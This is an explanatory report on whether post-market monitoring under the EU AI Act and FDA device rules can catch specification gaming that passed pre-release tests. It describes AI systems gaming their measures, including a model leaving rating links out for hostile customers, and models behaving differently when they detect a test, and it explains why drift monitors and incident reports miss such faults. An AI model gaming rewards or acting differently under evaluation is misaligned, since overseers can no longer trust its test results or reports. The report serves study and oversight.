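# Can post-market monitoring catch specification gaming that passed testing before release?

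## What specification gaming is and how it survives testing

Specification gaming happens when an AI system scores well on a measure without achieving the purpose behind it. Developers train software to score well on such measures, testers use them to decide whether a product is fit for release, and regulators write some of them into law. A system that games these measures can pass every check before release and still fail the people it serves. Lawmakers in the European Union and regulators in the United States therefore also rely on post-market monitoring, which means collecting and reviewing experience of a system in use to correct it. Whether monitoring can find what testing missed depends on how the gaming got past the tests and on what the monitors look at.

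The stated measure is the specification. It may be a label in a dataset, a score, a reward or a legal limit. Most specifications are proxies, which stand in for something harder to measure, as exam marks stand in for learning. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), an essay from the AI company DeepMind, draws on a list of about 60 cases in which a system satisfied the specification but not the goal behind it. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead. In another, a boat in a racing game earned reward for hitting green blocks along the course, and it circled, hitting the same blocks, instead of finishing the race.

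None of these cases requires an intent to cheat. Krakovna and colleagues attribute them to a badly specified task, not to a fault in the learning algorithm, which did what it was designed to do. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) likewise describes such behaviour as often optimising an objective exactly as written. The working definition in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) is an action that scores highly but that the developers or users did not intend. Requiring a high score keeps the term from covering every bad product. A model that does poorly on its own measure is merely inaccurate, and ordinary testing will usually reveal that.

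Better technology does not eliminate specification gaming. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a strong learning algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would have missed. A specification that worked well for one version of a product may therefore fail for the next. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built eight settings that each contained a loophole, including five unrelated to coding. Every leading language model they tried exploited the loophole at least some of the time in most settings.

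Such a system can pass pre-deployment testing (every check before sale or use) in three ways. The test may use the same flawed measure as the training. A shortcut the system learned in training may work as well on the test data. Or the system may behave differently during testing.

### When the test repeats the flaw

Large American health systems run care-management programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so in the 2010s many hospitals used commercial software to pick the patients who needed them most. By industry estimates, such tools scored roughly 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used example in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. They linked the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from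 2013 to 2015 to medical records and insurance claims. The hospital automatically marked patients who scored above the 97th percentile for enrolment, and prompted doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

The score was meant to identify need for care, but its specification was to predict a patient's total medical spending in the next year from one year's claims. Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. At the median score, these were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. The score was therefore well calibrated for both groups, meaning that its predictions matched what happened.

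Black patients at the 97th percentile were sicker than White patients there, with an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions compared with 3.8. Their blood pressure, blood sugar and kidney measurements were also worse. The software did not use race as an input, but Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute this gap to barriers such as transport and work, lower trust in the health system and how doctors treat Black patients. Because of the gap, an accurate forecast of spending gave Black patients a lower estimate of need than equally sick White patients. The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the enrolment line with sicker Black patients from below it until the difference in health disappeared. This raised the Black share of those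 automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

More testing of the same kind would not have helped. When the Society of Actuaries, a professional body, compared the ten most widely used algorithms of this type, including this one, it also measured accuracy by how well they predicted cost. The doctors' judgement did not close the gap either. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that drew patients at random from each band of scores.

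Obermeyer and colleagues used the same method to train models on different labels. The group rated as highest risk was 14.1% Black when the label was total cost and 26.7% Black when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The second group accounted for less of all spending (12.1% instead of 16.5%), a drawback for anyone concerned with budgets. The manufacturer then repeated the main analysis on 3,695,943 patients in its own national data and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A label that combined health with cost reduced that excess by 84%, to 7,758.

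The researchers call this label choice bias. The software did not exploit anything in the way the Lego arm seems to have done, but it still fits the definition because it scored highly on spending and failed to find the sickest patients. The failure was exposed by an independent measure of the true outcome, which nobody had used to train or test the system and which the system did not influence. To support that last condition, the researchers checked that the care programme had not greatly changed the health measures. Their measure was imperfect, since a patient who rarely sees a doctor collects fewer diagnoses, but that flaw would tend to hide illness among people with poor access to care, and the laboratory results supported the finding. The researchers were outside academics with unusual access to inputs, outputs and outcomes, and they published the finding in October 2019, about four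 years after the last of the patient data.

### When the shortcut also works in the test data

A model can label an example correctly for the wrong reason by relying on a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the right answer in its data but is not a sound reason for it. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a small network that sorts pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned the positions and ignored the shapes. Developers usually split one pool of data at random into a training set and a test set, so the test pictures had the same layout and the network did very well on them. When the researchers moved the shapes around, it did no better than guessing.

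Testing on a random split cannot distinguish these rules, because shape and position give the same answers throughout the pool. Geirhos and colleagues describe the same problem in medicine, where a model detected pneumonia on X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token that staff placed on the image, and used each hospital's usual rate of pneumonia to make its predictions. *SHORTKIT-ML* lists other examples, including models that used chest drains as a sign of a collapsed lung. Drains are a treatment for that condition, so these models work best on patients whom doctors have already diagnosed.

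Testing a model on data from another site can expose a shortcut if the shortcut is absent there. However, *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues, 2024) notes that a significant number of the AI medical devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lack validation at more than one site. Checking which parts of an image a model uses is not a reliable substitute. In *Mask of Truth*, researchers covered parts of medical images to see which regions models relied on. The accuracy figures gave strong evidence of shortcuts for chest X-rays but no sign of them for the detection of glaucoma, an eye disease. The researchers warn that a model may attend to the correct region and still use the wrong feature in it.

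Monitoring can expose the pneumonia model as soon as it reaches a new hospital, just by comparing its predictions with correct diagnoses. The care-management software, which predicted cost, would have passed again at any hospital in the country where spending followed the same pattern.

### When the system behaves differently under test

A system that detects a test can meet the specification only during the test, as Volkswagen's emissions software was designed to do. The concern with language models is that they may come to behave this way without anyone programming them to. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to tell a test from real use. According to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), this ability can skew test results in either direction. A model may behave well because the situation looks like a test, or badly because actions in a simulation have no consequences.

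It is unclear how much this distorts test results in practice. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 openly available models, found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition can diverge substantially. A review of earlier work in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison in which only five of 25 models showed a gap of more than 1 percent in how often they complied with requests under the two conditions. Most of that evidence comes from particular prompts and models, so later models could show larger effects. Still, of the ways gaming can survive testing, this is the one monitoring should have the best chance of catching, because the behaviour that the test failed to draw out is visible in ordinary use if somebody records it.

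### What monitors look at

The EU AI Act's *Article 3* defines a post-market monitoring system as all the activities by which providers collect and review experience from the use of their AI systems to identify any need for corrective or preventive action. A provider develops and markets a system, and a deployer uses it. The same article defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, so on paper the purpose matters more than the score. The FDA usually calls monitoring postmarket surveillance. In both settings, monitors work from signals, which are the records they look at, and the kinds of signal differ a good deal in what they can reveal.

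Inputs, outputs and logs are the easiest to monitor. A hospital can track the age of its patients, the make of its scanners, the spread of risk scores or the number of alerts without knowing whether any predictions were right. *TRIAGE* recommends using these measures as substitutes while true outcomes are not yet known, together with regular revalidation on new patients. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* adds user behaviour, such as how often clinicians override alerts and how long they take to respond. Automatic logs record each step the software took, but Balendran and colleagues observe that they may lack the clinical context in which an error occurred.

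Monitoring can also use feedback from people, such as surveys and ratings. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on three practitioner workshops for the US standards agency NIST and a review of 87 papers. One workshop participant expected users to ignore pop-up surveys, or only unhappy users to answer them. Models can also game ratings. In one setting built by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, a customer-service model had to send every customer a link for rating the conversation, and the researchers measured how much more often it left the link out for hostile customers than for friendly ones. Anyone monitoring only the average rating would have mistaken this exploit for good service.

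Complaints and incident reports depend on someone noticing a harm and connecting it with the software. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* considers them insufficient on their own because people rarely report problems with medical devices. They work better for a machine that breaks than for one that ranks people slightly wrongly. A patient whom the care-management software placed just below the cutoff would have seen no malfunction to report.

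The most direct signal is measured accuracy, which compares the system's outputs with what turned out to be true. Rao and colleagues found that it is often slow, costly or impossible to obtain. Using the system can also distort it. *Validation is not enough* gives the example of an early-warning score that triggers earlier treatment, which changes the outcome that auditors later use to judge the score. One way to avoid this is to get a new judgement made independently of the software. *Autonomous reporting* suggests that radiologists read a random sample of the chest X-rays that software has cleared as normal without a human reader.

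Reports of accuracy often use three figures. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and that a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom have it. Its sensitivity, the share of sick patients whom it flags, is 40 out of 50, or 80%. Its positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who are sick, is 40 out of 100, or 40%. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one, whatever the threshold for flagging. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. If two sick patients score 0.9 and 0.4 and two healthy ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the sick patient ranks higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. All three figures depend on the record of who is sick. If that record actually tracks who was expensive, a high AUROC means only that the model is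 good at finding expensive patients.

### Drift, and gaming from the first day

Much of the monitoring now in use looks for drift, a change after release that can lower performance. The inputs may change, as when a hospital buys a new scanner, or the relationship between inputs and outcomes may change, as when a new treatment makes an old warning sign less dangerous. Balendran and colleagues report that current techniques are mostly statistical tests for such shifts. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes several. Some compare recent images, scanner settings and model outputs with a reference set. Others use a CUSUM chart, which adds up small deviations over time so that a slow decline eventually stands out.

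If a system is already gaming its specification at release, a baseline measured then will include the gaming. If a hospital had plotted the care-management software's predicted costs against actual costs every month, separately for Black and White patients, the lines would have stayed close together for years and triggered no alarm. Rao and colleagues describe one category of monitoring as checking whether a system "continues to work as intended", which assumes that it did at the start. Participants in their workshops wanted performance baselines, and thresholds of deviation from them that would prompt a review. Such baselines can help detect decline, but they will miss a fault that never changes unless someone sets them using an independent measure.

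Specification gaming can show up as drift. When the pneumonia model arrived at new hospitals, its accuracy dropped, and a drift monitor could have correctly raised an alarm. But an engineer who read the drop as ordinary drift might retrain the model on the new hospital's images, which would restore the score by teaching the model the new hospital's token. Balendran and colleagues complain that monitoring puts less emphasis on understanding deviations than on detecting them. They propose that investigators reproduce the error and then test the parts of the system one at a time to find the cause. Gaming can also start after release, when a provider updates a product. Comparing the product before and after the update can then reveal the gaming, if the comparison includes a signal that the update made worse.

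### Four questions for every case

The usefulness of a monitoring scheme against gaming turns on four questions.

1. What does the signal record? A cost, a rating, an alert count and a death are different things, and each is at some distance from the purpose of the system.
2. Is the yardstick independent? A check that reuses the training label will repeat the label's error, and an outcome that the system has influenced may flatter it or count against it.
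3. Does an alarm require a change since release? If it does, a fault that was there from the first day can stay below the threshold indefinitely.
4. Who sees the signal, and who must act on it? In the care-management case the hospital held the medical records and the manufacturer controlled the label. The researchers had to bring the two together, and they worked on the new label without pay.

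## Articles 72 and 73 of the EU AI Act

Article 72 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, makes the provider responsible for monitoring a system after release, but the deployer ends up with most of the evidence about how well it works. The care-management case had a similar split between evidence and control. Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to national authorities. Whether either duty would expose specification gaming depends on what the provider must compare its system with and what data it can get.

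Both articles cover only high-risk AI systems. Some are products, or safety parts of products, covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I of the Act, such as those on medical devices, lifts and toys. Others have a use listed in Annex III. According to *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, these uses include hiring, schooling, policing, migration, the courts, biometrics, critical infrastructure and decisions on who gets essential services.

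### What Article 72 requires

The European Commission's *Article 72* page gives the text as amended in July 2026. Paragraph 1 requires the provider to set up and document a monitoring system proportionate to the technology and the product's risks. It sets no numerical requirements, so the provider decides how many deployers to follow, how often and with which measures, and would have to defend those choices if an authority questioned them.

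Under the core duty in Article 72(2), the provider must "actively and systematically" collect, document and analyse relevant data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, so waiting for complaints is not enough. The data must allow the provider to evaluate whether the system still complies with Chapter III, Section 2, which sets the Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems. These requirements cover risk management, training data, documentation, logs, information for deployers, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems.

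The paragraph combines a broad standard with a narrower one. The Act defines performance in terms of the system's intended purpose, meaning the use the provider intends. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the provider's "promotional or sales materials" count as evidence of that purpose, along with the instructions and technical documentation. If a company advertises software for finding the patients who most need care, then finding those patients is the software's purpose, whatever label its engineers used. Data on how well the software finds them would expose the gaming.

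However, the provider must use the data to evaluate compliance with Section 2, and a system can game its specification while formally complying. A provider that reads paragraph 2 narrowly will repeat the checks from its conformity assessment, the pre-release procedure that shows a system meets Section 2. If those checks used a flawed measure, the monitoring will use it too. The text better supports the broad reading, because the data must concern performance, but the article does not specify which measure of performance to use.

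Paragraph 3 requires the provider to base its monitoring on a written plan, which forms part of the technical documentation. Paragraph 4 lets makers of products covered by most of the laws in Annex I add this plan to a monitoring plan they already have, provided the level of protection is equivalent. Some financial institutions have the same option.

### Logs, declared accuracy and corrective action

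Article 72 relies on several other provisions for its evidence and its consequences, the most basic being the duty to build systems that log events automatically. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the logs must record events that help to identify risks, support the provider's monitoring and let the deployer follow the system's operation. The article specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification. Those systems must record when each use began and ended, which database they searched, which inputs produced a match and who verified the results. For other high-risk uses, the provider works out which events are relevant. A full log would record what the software received and produced, but usually not whether a rejected loan applicant would have repaid.

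Article 15 requires the system to maintain an appropriate level of accuracy throughout its life. The provider must declare that level, and the metric behind it, in the instructions for use. Monitors can use the declared figure to detect a decline in performance, but the provider chooses the metric. The maker of the care-management software could have declared how accurately the software predicted spending, and every later check would have confirmed that figure.

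Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system does not conform to the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, and tell the deployers. If the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the causes and inform the authorities. These duties begin only when the provider has reason to think something is wrong, and monitoring that keeps reproducing the declared accuracy gives it no such reason.

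The 2026 amendments could reduce these supporting requirements for some products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) allows limits on specific requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 where another EU law already gives equivalent protection. Those articles include the rules on logs, accuracy and corrective action, but Articles 72 and 73 are not among them. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify the cases in which these limits apply.

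### Whether providers can demand deployers' data

Under Article 72, relevant data "may be provided by deployers" or may come from other sources. This wording allows deployers to share data but does not require them to. Any right to the data under the Act would have to come from the deployer's duties, which the European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out.

Deployers must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and, "where relevant", inform the provider in accordance with Article 72. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a risk, they must tell the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay, and stop using it. They must keep any logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. These provisions do not entitle the provider to see those logs or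 to receive records of what happened to people afterwards.

A provider must therefore collect data but has no statutory right to the most useful part of it. Deployers must monitor on the basis of the provider's instructions, so the provider can write instructions that call for particular measurements. It can also make data sharing a condition of the contract, within the limits of data protection law. That may be easy for a large software company selling to small employers, but harder for a small company selling to a government ministry. Neither article obliges police forces to share sensitive operational data.

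Public authorities are in a better position than providers to bring together the information that providers and deployers hold separately. The amended Article 77 gives national bodies that protect fundamental rights, including those that enforce equality law, access to documentation through the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale. Where necessary, that authority must obtain the documentation from the provider or the deployer. An equality body that already suspects discrimination could use this route to get material from both companies, but the route is of little help in finding a problem that nobody suspects.

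The six-month minimum for keeping logs can also be too short to compare a system's scores with what later happened. Article 26 requires deployers to keep logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, which could be longer, but many will keep them for only six months. A loan can take years to go bad, and an employer may need a year to judge a new recruit. By then, the deployer may have deleted the record of how the software scored that person.

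### Reporting serious incidents under Article 73

Under the Act, an incident or malfunction counts as serious if it causes one of four kinds of harm, even indirectly: a death or serious damage to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider reports the incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it occurred.

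According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, the provider must report an incident immediately after establishing a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. In any event, it must report by a deadline counted from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer became aware of the incident.

| Type of incident | Latest date for the report |
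|---|---|
| Most serious incidents | 15 days after awareness |
| Death of a person | 10 days after awareness |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days after awareness |

A widespread infringement is a breach of EU law that harms the collective interests of people in several member states. A provider that does not yet have all the facts may file an incomplete report and finish it later. It must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule matters for specification gaming because retraining a model may erase evidence of what the old version had learned. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of the report. The law firm Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes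 Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) notes that these measures may include recalls, and that a company that fails to report risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

For medical devices, Article 73(10) limits the reporting duty to infringements of fundamental rights. Harm to a patient's health falls under the separate reporting system in EU device law. Paragraph 9 sets a similar limit for Annex III systems whose providers already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws. An authority that received only Article 73 reports would therefore learn about a diagnostic tool that discriminated unlawfully, but not about one that missed tumours at the same rate in every group of patients.

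The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on these reports by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft on 26 September 2025 and took comments until 7 November (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). No final version appears to have followed. Latvijas Banka's page, which takes account of the July 2026 amendments, still describes the guidance as a draft.

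The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets causation broadly. An incident causes a harm if the harm would not have occurred in the form it did without the incident, even if the link runs through a human decision. Its examples include a doctor who makes a wrong diagnosis after software misreads a scan, and an employer who considers only the applicants left after software has discarded highly qualified people because of their gender or ethnicity. The medical example would seldom lead to an Article 73 report, because software that analyses scans is normally a medical device and falls under paragraph 10.

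The draft sets a much stricter threshold for reporting infringements of fundamental rights. The Act does not require these infringements to be serious, as it does for the other harms, but the draft limits reporting to those that significantly interfere with rights "on a large scale", so that authorities are not flooded with reports that need no action. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), another law firm's summary, interprets this as excluding one-off or minor violations. The limit is sensible for an office with few staff, but it is less suited to a fault that appears as thousands of separate rejections at hundreds of employers, where each rejection looks minor to the people involved.

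Parts of the draft cover specification gaming without using the term. In one example, an electricity system decides whose power to cut using a proxy for household income, and so systematically cuts off poorer areas. In another, software ranks water pipes for replacement using a variable that correlates with the ethnicity of a neighbourhood. The draft treats both as possible serious incidents because of whom they harm, even if neither system has broken down or become less accurate.

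Elsewhere the draft describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, and a malfunction as a failure either to perform as intended or to uphold the performance stated in the technical documentation. A system that games its specification from the first day upholds its stated performance very well. To classify the gaming as a malfunction, its provider would have to rely on the words "as intended", and so would first have to discover that the stated measure did not match the intention.

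### What the 2026 amendments changed

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and amended Article 72. The article originally required the Commission to set a binding template for monitoring plans. It now calls for the Commission to issue guidance, including a template, by 2 September 2027. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a law firm's briefing, confirms that providers still need a plan but don't have to follow the template.

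The amendments also postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, which include the rules on logs, accuracy, corrective action and deployers' duties, now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The *Article 12* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu, an online edition of the Act, gives both dates.

Accounts conflict over when Articles 72 and 73 start to apply, because the postponement does not mention Chapter IX, which contains them. The Act's general date of application is 2 August 2026, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that the amendments left this date unchanged except for provisions with their own dates. The *Article 73* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu therefore dates incident reporting from August 2026, but Latvijas Banka states that the reporting duty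 will apply only from December 2027 and August 2028.

Articles 72 and 73 have formally applied since 2 August 2026, but they have little practical effect yet. They bind only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk are in Article 6, which is part of the postponed Section 1. Article 72 also requires providers to evaluate compliance with Section 2, which does not apply yet either. Article 111 supports this reading. As amended, it applies the Act to operators of high-risk systems placed on the market before the new dates only if those systems undergo significant design changes from those dates onward. This covers every system now on sale. A provider therefore has no enforceable duty under either article to monitor a CV screener, or to report an incident with one, before 2 December 2027.

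Article 111 is somewhat ambiguous because it refers to "the date of application of Chapter III", although different sections of that chapter start to apply at different times. The recitals, which explain the purpose of the amendments, refer to the period before "the relevant provisions" apply, which best fits the two postponed dates.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Articles 72 and 73, formally, but without high-risk systems to which they can attach |
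| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's guidance and voluntary template for monitoring plans |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III uses, including recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for regulated products, including medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities to comply, even if unchanged |

Under the amendments, the Act no longer applies directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add requirements reflecting Articles 72 and 73 to the machinery rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

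The case for the delay is mostly practical. The European Commission proposed the changes after a public consultation, a call for evidence and discussions with companies had pointed to difficulties in applying the Act. According to the recitals of the final regulation, the technical standards, the national authorities and the bodies that assess conformity were all late, and compliance was costing more than expected. Without the standards, a provider must guess what an "appropriate" level of accuracy is. On the template, lawmakers argued that providers should be free to fit monitoring to their own organisation.

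In November 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that civil society groups were urging EU leaders to back full enforcement of the Act. The argument for delay is weaker for incident reports than for accuracy, because a company needs no technical standard to report that its software has been turning away applicants from one ethnic group. It does need an authority to receive the report.

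The Act's exemption for older systems is the part most likely to let specification gaming continue. According to the recitals, a provider that lawfully sold even one unit before the deadline may keep selling units of the same type and model without new obligations, as long as the design stays the same. A product that has gamed its specification since release meets that condition if it is left unchanged. Replacing a bad label with a better one might well count as a significant design change and trigger the full set of duties, which gives a provider worried about the expense a reason to leave the fault alone. Lawmakers had a reasonable motive for the exemption, since re-certifying every existing product at once would be expensive, but they could have applied the monitoring and reporting duties to old products without re-certifying them.

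### A CV screener under both articles

An invented example shows how the duties would work together. A software company sells a tool that scores CVs from 0 to 100 and forwards the top fifth to an employer's recruiters. The company advertises that the tool finds the applicants best able to do the job. It trained the tool on past applications, labelled by whether a recruiter had invited the applicant to an interview. Busy recruiters had tended to invite people whose CVs repeated phrases from the job advertisement, so the model learned to give such CVs higher scores. The model achieved an AUROC of 0.90 on held-out applications from the same years, and the company declares this figure in its instructions.

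The tool has two of the weaknesses that let gaming survive testing. Its label, a recruiter's invitation, is a proxy for the ability to do the job, and repeating the advertisement is a shortcut that works as well in the test data as in the training data. No outside body would check the tool before release, because biometric systems are currently the only Annex III systems whose assessment can involve one. Suppose the company first sells the tool in January 2028, so the Act applies in full, and a chain of shops starts using it.

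Applicants soon begin to use chatbots that tailor each CV to the advertisement, and the average score in the logs rises from 48 to 63. A monitor that looks for drift would raise an alarm. The simplest response is to raise the cutoff so that the tool again forwards one applicant in five, but this leaves the shortcut in place. Article 72's clause on interaction with other AI systems gives the provider a reason to look further, since the chatbots and the screener are now working on each other's output.

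The check on declared accuracy is less useful. To repeat its original test, the company needs recent decisions by the chain's recruiters, which the chain may choose not to share. Even if it does, those decisions are no longer independent of the tool. The recruiters now receive only the CVs that the tool has forwarded, with scores attached, and they tend to invite the people at the top of the list. Their choices agree with the tool partly because it has influenced them, so the company could report in good faith that accuracy was holding up even if it had fallen.

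The chain's own monitoring under Article 26 might produce a clue. A recruiter may notice that many interviewees describe themselves in the same words and know less than their CVs suggest. But a shop manager who is disappointed with new staff has more familiar explanations, such as low pay or a poor interview. Unless the instructions tell the chain to look for this problem, it could follow them and still have nothing to pass on.

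The duty most likely to reveal the shortcut is the collection of performance data under Article 72, provided that the company plans a suitable test. It could take 500 CVs, insert phrases from the advertisement without changing anyone's experience or qualifications, and score them again. A 20-point rise in the average would show that the tool rewards the phrases themselves. This test is cheap and needs no data from the chain, but somebody must already suspect this particular shortcut. A broader test would compare the scores with an independent measure, such as a practical exercise marked by people who do not know the scores. That could reveal that the tool was selecting poorly even if nobody had guessed why. Once the company knew, it would have reason to consider the tool non-compliant, and Article 20 would require it to act.

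Article 73 would help only if the shortcut caused one of the listed harms. Suppose 200 of 1,000 applicants write their CVs in a second language and echo the advertisement less closely than the others do, and most of these 200 belong to an ethnic minority. The tool forwards 10 of the 200 (5%) and 190 of the other 800 (24%). EU law can treat a neutral criterion as discrimination if it puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage without good justification, and the Commission's draft gives recruitment software that excludes people by ethnicity as an example of a reportable infringement. A disparity like this across a whole chain would probably qualify. Under the draft, the chain should tell the provider within 24 hours of identifying the incident. The provider would then have to report it within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or within two days if the same practice amounted to a widespread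 infringement across several countries.

Someone would still have to notice the difference. Article 26 requires the employer to tell applicants that it uses such a system, so a rejected person would know that software had played a part. That person could complain to an authority but would have no way to see how others had fared. The employer could compare the groups if it knew who belonged to them. The 2026 amendments allow deployers as well as providers to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect bias and under strict safeguards. The regulation states that this permission does not oblige deployers to carry out such a check.

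If the shortcut disadvantages no protected group, Article 73 is unlikely to apply. Good applicants from every background lose interviews to people who copied the job advertisement, and the chain hires worse staff than it could have. The tool has failed at the purpose it was sold for, but nobody has died, no infrastructure has stopped and no law protecting fundamental rights has obviously been broken. The provider would therefore have nothing to report, even if the tool had wrongly rejected thousands of people.

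### The missing outcomes of rejected applicants

Even a provider with full access to the chain's records would lack important evidence about how well rejected applicants could have done the job, because an employer does not try out the people it rejects.

Suppose the chain gives a practical exercise to all 200 applicants the tool forwards, and 120 pass. The tool's positive predictive value is then 60%. The other 800 applicants take no exercise. If 80 of them would have passed, then 200 of the 1,000 applicants were suitable and the tool found 120 of them, a sensitivity of 60%. Picking 200 applicants at random would have found about 40, so the tool is doing well. But if 480 of the rejected applicants would have passed, then 600 were suitable and the tool found only 20% of them. Random selection would also have found about 120, so the tool adds nothing. The chain's records would be the same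 in both cases.

| | If 80 rejected applicants would have passed | If 480 rejected applicants would have passed |
|---|---|---|
| Forwarded applicants who pass | 120 of 200 | 120 of 200 |
| Suitable people among all 1,000 | 200 | 600 |
| Share of suitable people found | 60% | 20% |
| Suitable people found by picking 200 at random | About 40 | About 120 |

The tool's training and test data have the same gap. When the company built the training set, it recorded past applicants whom recruiters had not invited as negative examples, although nobody knew whether they could have done the job. The test set had the same labels. A monitor who collects more decisions of this kind gets a larger sample but still cannot tell whether the applicants who were not invited could have done the job, however long the monitoring continues.

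The chain could fill this gap by randomly choosing 50 of the 800 applicants whom the tool would reject and giving them the same exercise. About 5 would pass in the favourable case and about 30 in the unfavourable case. Chance would rarely hide a difference that large, so even this small sample would show which case applied. The markers should not know which applicants came from the random sample, because their expectations could affect the results.

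The idea resembles the proposal that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays cleared by software. It is harder to carry out in recruitment because rejected applicants take other jobs, whereas X-rays stay on file, so the employer must draw its sample while the vacancy is open. The employer must also spend time on people its software recommended rejecting, though part of the benefit goes to the provider and to future applicants. The provider can recommend such a sample in its instructions or negotiate for one in the contract. Article 72 does not require one, but the guidance due in September 2027 could recommend it for any system whose decisions determine which people's outcomes can be observed.

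## The FDA's reports of device malfunctions and injuries

Unlike Article 73 of the EU AI Act, American law on medical devices requires manufacturers to report some malfunctions that have not yet hurt anyone. The FDA has collected such reports since the 1980s and publishes them, so researchers can check what incident reporting has revealed about AI products in use. Nobody can yet do this under the EU Act.

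### Who must report, and what

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting* (2021), known as Part 803, divides reporting duties among manufacturers, importers and "user facilities". User facilities include hospitals, nursing homes and outpatient clinics, but not doctors' private offices.

| Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline after becoming aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions | FDA | 30 calendar days |
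| Manufacturer | Events that need action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, or that the FDA has asked about in writing | FDA | 5 working days |
| Importer | Deaths and serious injuries | FDA and manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
| Importer | Certain malfunctions | Manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
| User facility | Deaths | FDA and manufacturer | 10 working days |
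| User facility | Serious injuries | Manufacturer, or the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 working days |

Hospitals do not have to report malfunctions, although doctors, nurses and patients may do so voluntarily. Staff who use a device every day can therefore see it give poor results without having to tell anyone, unless it may have contributed to a patient's death or serious injury. The rule counts bad design, bad labelling and user error as ways a device can contribute. An injury is serious if it threatens life, does permanent damage or requires treatment to prevent permanent damage.

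Under the FDA's rules, a device malfunctions when it fails to meet its performance specifications or to perform as intended. The specifications include every claim in the labelling, and the intended use is the one the company labels or markets the device for. In principle, this definition covers specification gaming. Software sold to detect pneumonia does not perform as intended if it instead recognises which hospital an image came from, however well it scored in testing. But the manufacturer must report a malfunction only if a recurrence would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury. It need not report if someone qualified to make a medical judgement, such as a doctor or a biomedical engineer, reasonably concludes that a recurrence is unlikely to do such harm.

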